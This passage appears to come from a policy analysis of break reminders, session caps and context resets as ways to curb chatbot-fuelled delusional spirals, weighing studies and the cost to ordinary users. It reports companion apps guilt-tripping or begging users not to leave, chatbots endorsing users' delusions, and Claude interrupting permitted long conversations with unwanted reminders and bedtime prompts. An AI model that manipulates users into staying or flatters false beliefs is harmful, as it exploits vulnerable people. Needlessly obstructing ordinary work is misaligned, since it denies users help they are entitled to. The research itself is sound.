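People who used AI for more time each day did not benefit more from giving it up, but those who had held a ChatGPT account for longer did. This counts slightly against session caps, which are based on the assumption that the heaviest users have the most to gain from stopping. However, participants estimated their own daily use, and the trial probably included few people, if any, who used AI for fourteen hours a day. It also measured loneliness rather than belief, and the two may depend on use in different ways.

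Of the 263 people in the 14-day group who completed the final survey, 49 had used AI despite the ban, although they would have received $80 for complying. More people dropped out of the one-day group, perhaps because they stood to earn only $5.71 for abstaining. Zhao and colleagues reweighted the data to allow for this and got similar results.

Two weeks after the trial, the 14-day group reported using AI less than the one-day group did. Some participants shared their ChatGPT records, which showed no significant difference between the groups. Either too few people shared records to reveal a modest change, or people overestimated how much they had cut down.

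### Adding obstacles to each exchange

A company could also make a chatbot more awkward to use without blocking anyone. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (Chen and Gero, 2026), 24 people wrote short paragraphs with an ordinary chatbot, with no chatbot, and with six versions that added an obstacle to every exchange. After each task, they rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they felt the writing was their own. The average with the ordinary chatbot was 2.

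| Design | Obstacle | Rise in sense of ownership | Average messages sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think Multiplier | The message must have at least 20 words, and the reply is about half as long | 1.92 | 3.4 |
| User Echo | The user must draft an answer before the chatbot gives one | 1.04 | 3.5 |
| Hold Reveal | The reply is visible only while the user holds down four keys | 1.00 | No more than usual |
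| Timer Lockout | The reply disappears after 15 seconds, until the user reveals it again | 1.21 | No more than usual |
| Less is More | The reply is one sentence long | 1.38 | 6.0 |
| Elenchus | The chatbot replies only with questions | 2.25 | 3.4 |

People using the ordinary chatbot sent 2.1 messages and took 3.15 minutes on average. All six obstacles made the work harder and slower, and people took longer with any of them than when writing alone. Think Multiplier roughly doubled the time.

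Participants adapted to each obstacle. When the reply kept disappearing, they asked for summaries or gave up and wrote the paragraph themselves. When the chatbot gave only one sentence at a time, they broke their request into parts and sent almost three times as many messages. If agreement builds up with each exchange, as in the model by Chandra and colleagues, shorter replies could do more harm than good.

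Other participants got around the obstacles. One met the 20-word minimum by adding strings of repeated letters, and another pasted the chatbot's own text back into the message. Neither had a strong reason to persist, since they were writing practice paragraphs for a $30 gift card. A user who believes he has made a great discovery would presumably try harder to get around such limits.

A stronger sense of ownership is welcome in a student's essay but might be harmful in a delusional spiral, because someone may defend a false theory more fiercely if they feel they worked it out themselves. Elenchus, which asked questions such as "Have you considered...?", raised ownership the most, although it is also the design most likely to encourage doubt. Chen and Gero did not test whether any of the designs changed what people believed.

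Chen and Gero also rejected several ideas before the experiment because they seemed to do little except obstruct, including replies with random capital letters, text that shook on the screen, and symbols in place of some nouns. They also rejected a long delay before each reply, which would in effect limit the pace of conversation, because they thought it was disproportionate to such short exchanges and likely to feel like a punishment.

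That was a designer's judgement, as the 24 participants never tried the delay. It also reflects the study's aim of keeping people involved in their work rather than making them stop. Chen and Gero accept that delays may suit products meant to discourage use. No one has tested whether slower replies would help someone in a delusional spiral.

### Chatbots that resist a goodbye

A reminder or a cap gives users a reason to leave, but the chatbot's reply may discourage them from going. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o played the user in 200 conversations with each app. In each conversation, it exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then said it was leaving.

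Two of the researchers checked the replies for emotional pressure, such as complaints that the user was leaving too soon or hints that the companion would suffer. They found it in 59 per cent of replies from PolyBuzz, 57 per cent from Talkie, 31 per cent from Replika, 26.5 per cent from Character.ai and 13.5 per cent from Chai. Flourish, an app designed for mental wellness, produced none, so companies can evidently choose whether their companions behave this way.

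The researchers then tested whether the pressure works. They analysed results from 1,161 American adults who chatted for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then sent a farewell message. Jessie gave one of six replies, chosen at random, after which participants could leave or chat for up to ten more minutes.

| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Average time stayed (seconds) | Average further messages |
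|---|---|---|
| Wished the user a peaceful day | 16 | 0.2 |
| Said there was one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 |
| Pretended to grab the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 |
| Complained of not getting an answer | 55 | 1.5 |
| Complained that the user was leaving already | 43 | 1.0 |
| Begged the user to stay | 42 | 0.9 |

The researchers report that such replies increase engagement up to 14 times. As with the gambling pop-ups, the multiple sounds large because the starting figure is tiny. The most effective reply kept people for less than 90 seconds longer, which matters little in a single conversation. The delay might matter more at two in the morning, if a user who stays to hear one more thing starts a new subject.

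Participants stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. The hint that the chatbot had something left to say made them curious, while the other replies mainly made them angry enough to answer back. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 of the conversations that continued, and in three-quarters of them the participant repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were polite, even when the chatbot had just claimed to be holding them by the arm.

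The effect on real users could be larger or smaller. It could be larger because someone who has talked to the same companion for months may feel guilty about leaving, while participants had known Jessie for 15 minutes and guilt did not explain why they stayed. It could be smaller because participants were saying goodbye on the experiment's instructions and may have had nowhere else to be. In a later experiment, the tactics also made people more inclined to stop using the app, so a company that uses them may lose customers.

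In three collections of real conversations, users said goodbye in only 12 to 23 per cent. Farewells were more common in longer conversations, perhaps partly because these offer more opportunities for one. De Freitas and colleagues did not test how companions respond to a user who mentions a break reminder. But a rule requiring reminders would be easy to undermine unless it also covered what the chatbot writes next. ChatGPT regularly ended its replies to Brooks with an offer of further work, which resembles the most effective of the tactics, whether or not anyone intended it to keep him there.

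### Simulated tests of safer replies

Researchers have tested changes to chatbots' replies more than limits on chatbot use, though mostly with simulated users. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) used 30 fictional people based on 40 reported cases in which chatbots had reinforced delusions. A language model played each person for 16 turns, in one version as distressed and in another as both distressed and delusional. The character grew more distressed during the conversation and spoke of suicide, self-harm or harming others in the last four turns.

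Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 endorsed the user's delusion to some degree in fewer than 5 per cent of their replies. Llama-3.3-70B did so in 41 per cent, and three smaller models in 53 to 61 per cent. The delusion also made some models less likely to direct the user to help. OLMo-3-7B directed distressed users to help in 37.2 per cent of its last four replies, but in only 8.3 per cent when the user was also delusional. When asked to rate the user's distress, the models recognised it about equally well with or without the delusion.

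Aquilina and colleagues then tried seven ways of improving the replies of the four weaker models. In some, the model first assessed the user's distress or delusions, or wrote itself advice on how to respond. None of the seven was a pause, a cap or a reminder. Only one method significantly reduced endorsement of delusions in the delusional conversations. It had the model judge whether the user was delusional and then write advice for its own reply.

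Even this method depended on classifying messages correctly, which some models did badly. OLMo-3-7B missed 80 per cent of delusional messages, while Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 62 per cent of messages from users who were only distressed.

Having the model summarise the conversation before each reply lowered the odds that it would direct the user to help by 39 per cent. It also seemed to increase endorsement of delusions, though that result was less certain. Aquilina and colleagues suggest that the model rehearses the delusion by writing the summary. Chat applications that summarise old messages to save space might have the same problem, but they replace the messages with the summary, whereas the model in the experiment received both.

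The researchers also varied how many turns passed before the user's distress deepened, but this made no difference to the average result. This was the closest the study came to testing pace, though it changed the number of messages and not the time between them.

The more consecutive replies in which a model had accepted the user's delusional premises, the less often it referred the user to help (a correlation of −0.44). Aquilina and colleagues call this accumulated acceptance "narrative debt". Resetting the context would clear it, but the correlation does not show that later replies would improve, because models that readily accept delusions may also be the ones that rarely suggest help.

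Very small changes to a chatbot's instructions sometimes have a clear effect. In the experiment by Shimgekar and colleagues, delusion-related language declined after a two-sentence instruction gave the chatbot the user's score and told it to respond accordingly. In Aquilina and colleagues' experiment, having a model judge the user's delusions without writing itself advice was not clearly effective. The results may differ because Shimgekar and colleagues took their score from a separate classifier, while Aquilina and colleagues' models relied on their own judgement. A student poster by Chung reports that instructions to keep a simulated user grounded in reality also reduced endorsement of delusions, and that the benefit grew as the conversation went on.

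All these methods let users talk for as long as they like. If they work with real people, they would weaken the case for caps. But simulations can't show whether improving replies works better than adding breaks, because breaks can only help through things that simulated users don't do, such as sleeping, getting hungry or telling a friend about the theory.

### A trial that would fill the gap

A useful trial would separate a break's effect on the user from a reset's effect on the chatbot. Researchers could have healthy adults discuss a harmless false claim, such as an invented story about how a town got its name, with a chatbot set to agree with them. After the thirtieth of 60 exchanges, the researchers would randomly assign each participant to one of four conditions.

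| | Context kept | Context reset |
|---|---|---|
| No break | One continuous conversation | A new conversation straight away |
| Overnight break | The same conversation the next day | A new conversation the next day |

Participants would rate their confidence in the claim from 0 to 100 at the start, before and after the interval, at the end, and a month later. At the end they would also read good evidence against the claim and rate their confidence again. These ratings would measure both parts of belief entrenchment.

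If confidence fell after the overnight break even when the context was kept, that would be the first direct support for premise 4. If only the reset made a difference, companies could clear the context without making users take a break. The experiment would also show whether participants repeated the claim to the new chatbot and continued from where they had left off.

The number of people needed depends on the smallest effect worth detecting. For a comparison of two equal groups, the usual formula is

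number in each group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

where d is the difference in standard deviations, 1.96 corresponds to the usual threshold for statistical significance, and 0.84 gives the trial an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect. If confidence ratings had a standard deviation of 25 points, a five-point difference would be a d of 0.2 and would require 392 people in each group, or 784 in all. The same 784 people could be used to test both the break and the reset, because half of them would have each. With a fifth of participants dropping out, as in the trial by Zhao and colleagues, the researchers would need to recruit 980. To find out whether a reset helps more after a break than without one, they would need about four times as many.

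Such a trial would deliberately persuade people of something false, so the researchers would have to exclude anyone with a history of psychosis or mania and correct the claim afterwards. Moore and colleagues did not compare chatbots in live conversations for DelusionEval, citing the difficulty of designing a suitable protocol. A belief about a town's name is also a poor substitute for a belief that one has broken the world's encryption. If a break failed to shift the milder belief, it would probably not shift the stronger one, but success with the milder belief would be much weaker evidence of how a break would affect the stronger one.

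Reminders and caps work by getting people to stop, so the first trial can't test them because it fixes the number of exchanges. A chatbot company could test them on its own users. After someone had chatted for, say, two hours, the software would randomly assign them to no intervention, a reminder, a 15-minute break, or the same break plus a context reset. Unlike the Danish gambling trials, this one would include only people who reach the two-hour mark.

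The company could then compare the groups' total use over the following week, how long users stayed off the chatbot at night, and how often they endorsed a delusion in their messages. A sample of users could also answer questions about their beliefs, and volunteers could install an extension like the one Zhao and colleagues used, to show whether they had switched to another chatbot. Psychiatric emergencies are rare, so even a very large trial would probably record too few to compare. Researchers would have to judge the limits mainly by their effects on sleep, use and belief.

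## What limits cost other users

Even if trials showed that limits protect people in delusional spirals, the argument would still depend on premise 5, that the burden on everyone else is acceptable. Most conversations end long before any plausible limit would apply, so most users would lose nothing. People with long sessions would lose anything from a few seconds with a break reminder to an evening's work or company with a session cap. Only well-worded reminders, limits that users choose for themselves and very high caps seem mild enough to apply to adults in general.

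### How long ordinary conversations are

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) reports the length of real conversations in two collections. The median was two exchanges in WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT logs. In ShareChat, which covers several chatbots, it was three for ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok and one for Perplexity. The means were higher, at 7.5 for ChatGPT and 11.2 for Gemini, because a few very long conversations raise the average. Even among the harmed users whose logs Moore and colleagues collected, the median conversation had only 14 messages, or about seven exchanges.

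In *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), conversations about tutoring and about health or self-care were the longest, averaging 3.13 turns, followed by relationships and personal reflection (2.96) and creative ideas (2.91). Translation averaged 1.35 turns. A limit on length would therefore affect people who are studying as well as people who are confiding in the chatbot.

Personal conversations are a small part of general use. Zhao and colleagues cite an analysis of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which practical guidance, information and writing accounted for about 77 per cent of use, and relationships or personal reflection for 1.9 per cent of messages. Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) classed 2.9 per cent of about 4.5 million conversations as emotional or psychological in purpose, with companionship and roleplay together below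 0.5 per cent. These shares count conversations or messages rather than hours, so they may understate activities that people continue for hours at a time.

Figures on time are scarcer. In the four-week trial described in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), 981 people averaged 5.32 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and the heaviest user averaged 27.65. Few of them would have seen an hourly reminder. But many were following daily conversation prompts from the researchers, so the figures don't reliably show how heavy users behave by choice. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) reports that as use rose, casual conversation and small talk grew more as a share of use than any other category. If that is true more widely, time limits would disproportionately affect people who use a chatbot for company.

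### Who has long sessions

Programmers are the clearest example of long use that is usually harmless. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions with coding agents, which edit files and run commands as well as reply. The sessions contain more than 229,000 prompts, about 13 each. Users of one agent, Claude Code, interrupted it or objected to its output after about half of their prompts. Many of these users prolonged the session by disagreeing with the software, the opposite of what happens in a delusional spiral.

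Students sometimes have long sessions too. In *Penny* (2026), 119 learners of English had 4,651 writing sessions with a chatbot. The median session lasted about seven minutes but the mean was about 32, so a minority must have been much longer, although some learners may have left the window open.

People who use a chatbot for their mental health may spend far more time on it. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (2026) covers 1,283 users of Ash, a chatbot designed for this purpose, over 28 days. The top fifth logged at least 5,061 minutes each, or about three hours a day, and the heaviest user more than ten hours a day. The app may have been open but idle for some of that time. If the logged times are accurate, a cap of two hours a day would have cut into the use of more than a fifth of these people.

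In Anthropic's data, people used conversations of 50 or more messages to work through trauma or workplace conflicts, discuss whether AI is conscious, and collaborate on creative projects. Coaching and counselling conversations sometimes turned into companionship as they grew longer. Conversations about AI consciousness can also be part of delusional spirals, so neither length nor subject is enough to show whether a conversation is doing harm.

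Disabled people may need more time for the same task. Someone who types with an eye-tracker, or listens to every reply through a screen reader, might need three hours to do what another person does in one. A cap on hours would then allow the slower user a third as much help. A cap on messages would be fairer to slow typists, but harder on someone with a poor memory who has to ask the same question several times.

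Others talk to a chatbot because they have few alternatives. When Anthropic examined 37,657 conversations in which people sought personal guidance, over three-quarters concerned health, careers, relationships or money. Some users told Claude that they could not afford professional help, according to an article from the University of Michigan. Even people who can afford a therapist can rarely reach one in the middle of the night.

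### A three-hour coding session under each limit

Suppose a programmer plans to send a chatbot 60 messages between seven and ten in the evening. She sends 30 one minute after the previous message, and the other 30 after five minutes of reading and testing. The table shows how each limit would change her evening if she spends eight seconds on each reminder (about as long as gamblers in Caillon and colleagues' experiment left written messages open) and ten minutes explaining her project again after each context reset.

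| Limit | What happens | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Break reminder every hour | She closes two boxes | 16 seconds |
| Forced break of 15 minutes every hour | She waits twice and finishes at 10.30 | 30 minutes |
| Context reset every hour | She explains the project again twice | 20 minutes |
| Tempo limit of two minutes between messages | She waits an extra minute before each of the 30 quick messages | 30 minutes |
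| Session cap of two hours a day | She has to stop at nine | The last hour's work, until tomorrow |

She might lose more than 16 seconds to the reminders. If each one makes her lose her train of thought and she takes two minutes to recover it, she loses about four minutes in total. She might lose less than half an hour to the forced breaks, because she can test code or eat supper during them.

A reset is less disruptive for users who have notes. *Codified Context* (2026) describes a software project whose developer kept background information in files for the coding agent to read. Over 283 sessions, more than 80 per cent of the human prompts had 100 words or fewer, which is consistent with such files reducing the need to explain things again. A reset might also improve the replies, since accuracy tends to fall as the context grows. Someone halfway through a novel, or a long conversation about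 a death in the family, is less likely to have such notes.

A reset can also hurt users emotionally. Marginally Interesting's *Building AIs that grow with you* (2026) describes its writer's surprise at feeling "a real sense of loss" when a conversation reached Claude's maximum length. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) found that knowing a companion chatbot was artificial did not prevent teenagers from feeling guilt, grief or distress. For people this attached, clearing the conversation may be worse than losing an hour.

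The tempo limit delays only quick exchanges, but the total delay depends heavily on what counts as an action. In *Codified Context*, each human prompt led to about six turns that the agents took on their own. If each of the programmer's 60 messages also led to six turns, and the two-minute delay applied to all 360, the delays alone would total 12 hours. A tempo limit for chatbots would therefore have to exempt the software's own steps.

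The session cap is most disruptive if she has a deadline that night. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, two weeks without AI made no significant difference to how long people worked, but people can work the same hours and get less done. A cap is also more disruptive when it comes as a surprise. A warning at 8.45 would let her save her work and choose a sensible place to stop.

### Reminders that a chatbot is not human

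The wording of a reminder can do more harm than the interruption. New York requires companion chatbots to notify users at least every three hours that the chatbot is software and has no human feelings. These notices interrupt use, as break reminders do, but are meant to prevent emotional dependence. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study health and technology, argued in a February 2026 opinion paper that the notices may fail or backfire.

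UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* cites studies showing that people attached to chatbots already know that these are not human. This knowledge may even encourage attachment, because people confide more in something that cannot judge them or gossip, and confiding strengthens closeness. A reminder that their one source of support isn't a person may also sadden isolated users. The researchers fear that, in the most extreme cases, it could contribute to suicidal thoughts.

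In an interview, *How to signal chatbots aren't human* (Higley, 2026), Campos-Castillo acknowledges that the best timing and wording for reminders are unknown and calls for research on both. The argument has another weakness. If users already know that the chatbot isn't human, a reminder shouldn't make them confide more or feel much sadder, unless bringing the fact to mind has its own effect. But if it does, reminders might also weaken attachment in some people, as legislators hope. Only an experiment could show which effect is larger, and the opinion paper doesn't report one.

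The risk to isolated users is still a good reason for break reminders not to mention that the chatbot isn't human. A message like "You've been chatting for three hours. Would you like to stop here for tonight?" suggests a pause without belittling the user's companion. Laestadius also wants to know when companies should withhold reminders, since a message that is harmless during small talk may be painful during a conversation about loneliness.

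### Complaints about Claude

Two features of Claude show how automatic interventions can annoy people who are in no danger. The first was a "long conversation reminder", which Anthropic's software added to long chats as instructions for Claude rather than the user. It told Claude to avoid praise, assess the user's theories critically and not reinforce beliefs that might be symptoms of mania or psychosis. Users could read these instructions if they opened the log of Claude's reasoning.

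Fitzgerald, in *The Long Conversation Problem*, calls this dehumanising surveillance. He quotes a user who said that every sufficiently long conversation had turned into a discussion of the reminders, "essentially making Claude unusable for extended conversation". He asserts that users suffered psychological harm, but his article is a polemic and doesn't show that any did, or how many people were affected. But he reasonably objects that the instructions appeared regardless of the subject or the user's expertise, so an engineer would have been treated the same as a person in a delusional spiral after the same number of messages.

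Fitzgerald proposes making safeguards invisible, which would reduce the irritation by keeping users ignorant of why the replies had changed. It would be better for Claude to avoid flattery from the first message. Users would then have no sudden change in tone to resent, and someone with a false theory would not have to wait hours for an honest opinion.

The second feature was an accident. In 2026 hundreds of people reported that Claude had told them to go to sleep, sometimes repeatedly (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Claude is telling users to go to sleep mid-session*). Some found this thoughtful, but others found it annoying, especially as Claude often misjudged the time. It regularly told one user to go to bed at about 8.30 in the morning. An Anthropic employee called the behaviour "a bit of a character tic" that the company hoped to fix. A reminder that used the device's clock would get the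 time right, but it would still be wrong about people who work at night.

### Cutting someone off in a crisis

A cap would do the most harm if it ended a conversation just after someone had disclosed suicidal thoughts. The person might take it as a rejection, and the chatbot could not follow up. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) lists limitations that chatbots may acknowledge in such conversations, including that they can't call emergency services or check on the user the next day. A human helper who had to leave could arrange both. There seem to be no data on what happens to people cut off at such a moment, but the possible harm is serious enough that any cap should have an exception for crises.

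Anthropic has already made a similar exception. It gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 the ability to end persistently abusive conversations, but directed the models not to use it if users might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others.

A cap can exempt users in crisis and still apply to most others if the software raises few false alarms. Suppose a cap would stop 1,000 people on a given night, five of whom are in crisis. If the software recognises four of the five and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the other 995, it will exempt about 24 people, and the cap will still apply to the other 976. At the 62 per cent false-alarm rate of one small model that Aquilina and colleagues tested, it would exempt more than 600 people.

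The more serious problem is that the software misses the fifth person in crisis. Long conversations may make such misses more likely. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026) tested six models on everyday conversations of 21 turns, in which a user gave signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse, none of which amounted to a crisis on its own. The two Claude models met the researchers' standards in 68 to 97 per cent of conversations when the signs were close together, but in 59 to 87 per cent when they were spread out. The gap was larger for the other four models. Somebody who mentions lost sleep at message 20 and hopelessness at message 200 could easily fail to trigger an exception.

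Keeping the whole conversation open carries a risk too. In DelusionEval, GPT-5.4 more often failed to discourage self-harm when it received more of the user's history. Anthropic notes that a model tends to stay consistent with earlier replies it treats as its own, which makes it harder to change course. An exception that only lifted the cap would therefore leave a person in crisis talking to a less reliable chatbot.

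A safer design would warn users before the cap, then leave a restricted conversation open to everyone after it. Users could discuss their immediate safety and get help reaching a crisis line or a friend, but could not resume the earlier subject. The chatbot would receive a short note of any danger signs, but not the rest of the earlier conversation. This design wouldn't depend on detecting a crisis beforehand, and users would gain little by pretending to be suicidal. It could still go wrong with someone like Allan Brooks, who thought his theory was itself an urgent matter of public safety.

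### Conversations that help people

A limit can also prevent conversations that would have helped. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), for example, more than 2,000 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and then discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, which the researchers had instructed to argue against it. Three rounds of conversation reduced belief in the theory by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect was still there two months later.

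A chatbot can also help people with painful beliefs about themselves. Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné (2026), in *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?*, randomly assigned 254 adults who had been through a breakup to a session with a chatbot or to surveys alone. The chatbot, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, asked about the breakup, looked for a belief such as "I'm not good enough", and helped the person examine the evidence and consider other explanations. Sessions typically took about 20 minutes. Because models tend to agree with users, the researchers used a second request to the model at every turn to check whether the belief had been challenged.

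After a week, distress had fallen by 9.2 points in the chatbot group and 3.7 points in the control group, a difference of 0.70 standard deviations. After about a month the difference had shrunk to 0.26, mainly because the control group had continued to recover. The true benefit may be smaller, because a third of participants did not complete the one-week survey. The control group also had no conversation of any kind, so some of the chatbot group's improvement could have come from attention or expecting to feel better.

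Most of the limits under discussion would not have interfered with either experiment, because the sessions were too short to trigger an hourly reminder or reach a two-hour cap. A very strict cap would have disrupted one of them. Microsoft's original limit of five turns on Bing would have allowed the three rounds about a conspiracy theory but stopped the breakup session well before its end. Menzel and colleagues themselves capped the session at 18 turns, so a capped conversation can still be useful if it is planned to fit.

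These studies show that short conversations can correct beliefs, but they don't show that long ones do it better, and the evidence for long conversations is weaker. In the simulations by Chandra and colleagues, more exchanges with an impartial chatbot brought users closer to the truth. In Anthropic's data, people's messages became slightly more positive during supportive conversations, but people often begin by describing a problem, which would produce the same pattern without any lasting benefit. Still, if the chatbot's replies determine whether a long conversation entrenches a belief or corrects it, a limit based on length alone will stop some conversations that would have corrected beliefs along with some that would have entrenched them.

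### Asymmetric paternalism and autonomy

Whether these costs are acceptable is a question of ethics as well as measurement. One well-known test is asymmetric paternalism, which Camerer, Issacharoff and colleagues (2003) proposed in *Regulation for Conservatives*. A policy passes if it greatly helps people who make mistakes while costing little or nothing to those who do not. Leaving aside companies' profits, the policy is worthwhile when

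*p* × *B* − (1 − *p*) × *C* − *I* > 0

where *p* is the share of people who would otherwise make the mistake, *B* is the benefit to each of them, *C* is the cost to each other person, and *I* is the cost of running the policy. The total depends on the number of people interrupted for each one at risk, but a policy with a very small *C* can be acceptable even to someone who thinks that few people need it.

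A cooling-off period for door-to-door sales lets a buyer who gave in to a persuasive salesman cancel within a few days, and a buyer who really wanted the item loses almost nothing. A forced break from a chatbot has the same purpose but burdens careful users more, because they lose access along with the careless ones.

Critics can object that even a limit that causes little inconvenience is disrespectful. Adults are entitled to spend an evening however they like, even on a hopeless theory, and a company that stops them is judging how they should use their own minds. The objection is stronger here than for gambling limits, because a chatbot limit restricts reading, writing and asking questions. It applies mainly to limits that people can't refuse, since a reminder leaves the decision with the user.

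John Stuart Mill, the philosopher most associated with this objection, argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that if a bridge may be dangerous and a person knows the risk, we should warn him rather than forcibly stop him from crossing. But he made an exception for children, people who are delirious, and anyone in "some state of excitement or absorption" that prevents proper reflection. A user fourteen hours into a conversation may be in such a state, and may later be glad of an interruption.

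The evidence that absorbed users would welcome an interruption is weak. Some people liked it when Claude told them to go to bed, but just over half of the gamblers who saw written pop-ups in Caillon and colleagues' study found them disturbing, and only about one gambler in a hundred sets a deposit limit when offered one. Companies could find out by asking users the next day whether they were glad of a reminder. Mill's exception also depends on the person's state of mind, which a timer doesn't measure. The programmer working until ten is absorbed too, but her judgement may be sound.

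Break reminders easily pass the cost half of the test if they are infrequent and don't mention the chatbot's lack of feelings. Their weakness is *B*, since people may dismiss them. Caps that users set in advance also pass, because the people they restrict have chosen them. So does an offer to continue in a new conversation while saving the old one.

Forced breaks, compulsory resets and tempo limits fail as general rules for adults. Each would take 20 or 30 minutes from the programmer's evening, and nobody has shown that any of them weakens a false belief. A two-hour cap fails more clearly, because it would deprive people of paid work, study and sometimes their only company. Closing chatbots overnight would protect sleep more directly, but it would cut off night workers and people in distress when nobody else is awake.

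Hardly any programmers or students would notice a very high cap, such as the 12-hour daily limit at Melbourne's casino, if it counted only active use and made an exception for crises. For Brooks, who averaged 14 hours a day, it would have cut use by about two hours a day, leaving him more time to sleep.

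## Whom a limit should cover

A timer can't distinguish a programmer working late from someone in a delusional spiral, so the burden on other users depends on whom the limit covers. On plausible assumptions, a cap on everyone would interrupt more than a hundred other people for each person showing signs of psychosis or mania. Legislators have mostly chosen to cover children instead. A limit for children is easier to defend, but it would not have protected Allan Brooks, an adult, and companies still have to find out which users are adults.

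### Four possible rules

A limit could cover everyone, children, people who show signs of risk, or people who choose it. Each option requires a company to know different things about its users and leads to different mistakes.

| Whom the rule covers | What the company must know | Whom the rule misses | Who bears the cost needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | How long each account is in use | People who come to harm before reaching the limit | Anyone who is well and has long sessions |
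| Children | Each user's age | Adults, and children who pass as adults | Children at no risk, and adults who pass as children |
| People showing signs of risk | What users write, or how their use changes | Anyone whose signs the software overlooks | Anyone the software flags by mistake |
| People who choose a limit | Nothing | Most people, if uptake is as low as in gambling | Few people, since they chose the limit |

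Age is the easiest vulnerability to write a rule for, because a company can establish a user's age once and it changes predictably. An adult's vulnerability may begin with a week of bad sleep and end within a month. Neither Brooks nor the student whom Østergaard describes had a history of mental illness, so a rule for people with a diagnosis would not have covered them.

If users choose their own limits, nobody has to identify who is at risk. But if only one user in a hundred set a limit, as with deposit limits in gambling, then in a group of a million users with 700 at risk, only about seven of the 700 would have one. Melbourne's casino requires everyone who uses its machines to set a limit, and a chatbot company could likewise ask every user to pick a daily maximum. Some would pick 24 hours, which would have no effect. But someone who picked four hours on an ordinary afternoon would still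 have that limit at three in the morning, if she couldn't raise it on the spot.

### Session length as a warning sign

Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026), in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used a chatbot at least once a week. Participants reported how often they used chatbots, how long each session lasted, how long ago they had started and whether their use had grown. They also rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that they were dependent on chatbots. The researchers compared two groups, the 74 who agreed and the 216 who did not.

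Frequency of use had a correlation of 0.53 with self-reported dependence. Dependent participants typically used a chatbot several times a day, and the others several times a week. Change in use had a correlation of 0.35 with dependence. Dependent participants typically reported that their use had increased a lot, and the others that it had increased a little. Session length did not differ significantly between the groups. Milton and colleagues note that this conflicts with laws on companion chatbots, which treat long sessions as a sign of problematic use.

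Session length may still be useful despite this finding. The researchers reported a difference only if it was significant after correction for 70 comparisons and larger than 0.7 standard deviations, so they could have missed a moderate link. The study also measured dependence, not delusion. Participants mostly described relying on chatbots for schoolwork, decisions and reassurance, and only five people in the dependent group used them for companionship. A student who asks a chatbot forty short questions a day may be dependent in this sense without being delusional.

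Frequency of use would be a poor trigger for a limit, since many office workers use a chatbot several times a day. A sharp change in use is more promising, because it is measured against each person's past use. It would probably have flagged Brooks, whose use rose to fourteen hours a day. But it would also flag people with a new job or a thesis deadline, and it might miss someone whose use had been very high for months.

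Some harm may happen too quickly for a time limit to prevent it. In a *Science* study by Cheng and colleagues, quoted in a July 2026 analysis for the California Assembly's privacy committee, even a single interaction with a sycophantic chatbot left people more convinced that they were right in a personal conflict. Most reports of delusions in the survey of chatbot harms described earlier also did not mention intensive use.

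### A million weekly users

Even if long sessions were much more common among people at risk, most people with long sessions would not be at risk, because so few users are. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The Assembly committee's analysis puts this at roughly 560,000 people.

Suppose a chatbot has a million weekly users, 700 of whom show such signs, and that half of those 700 exceed a cap, as do 5 per cent of the other users. The half and the 5 per cent are assumptions, since companies do not seem to have published the real shares. The cap would stop 350 of the people at risk and miss the other 350. It would also stop 49,965 other users, or about 143 for each person at risk it stopped.

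The general formula is

others stopped per person at risk = [(1 − *p*) × *f*] ÷ (*p* × *s*)

where *p* is the share of users at risk, *s* is the share of those people who exceed the cap, and *f* is the share of everyone else who does. The table keeps *p* at 0.07 per cent and varies the two assumptions.

| People at risk who exceed the cap (%) | Others who exceed it (%) | People at risk stopped | Others stopped | Others per person at risk |
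|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 350 | 49,965 | 143 |
| 90 | 5 | 630 | 49,965 | 79 |
| 20 | 5 | 140 | 49,965 | 357 |
| 5 | 5 | 35 | 49,965 | 1,428 |
| 50 | 1 | 350 | 9,993 | 29 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 35 | 999 | 29 |

In the fourth row, people at risk are no more likely than others to exceed the cap, so the cap works no better than stopping people at random. The last row could describe a very high cap, such as 12 hours a day. Such a cap would leave almost everyone uninterrupted, but it would miss 665 of the 700 people at risk.

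The figure of 0.07 per cent is uncertain too. It is more than a year old, it is based on signs in messages rather than diagnoses, and it includes people whose illness is unrelated to chatbots. It may also leave out people like Brooks, whose therapist did not think he was psychotic. If twice as many users were at risk, the ratio in the first row would fall to about 71.

Whether 143 to one is acceptable depends on what the limit does to the 143. If each of them spends eight seconds closing a break reminder, they lose 19 minutes in total. But if the reminder ends only one long session in a hundred, as the first pop-up on win2day did, some 14,000 people lose a total of about 32 hours for each person at risk who stops. If a cap makes each of the 143 lose an hour's work, they lose 143 hours for each person at risk who stops, even if the cap always works.

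### What a risk detector would change

A company could instead use software that looks for signs of risk in what people write. Suppose the software flags 80 per cent of the people at risk and 1 per cent of everyone else.

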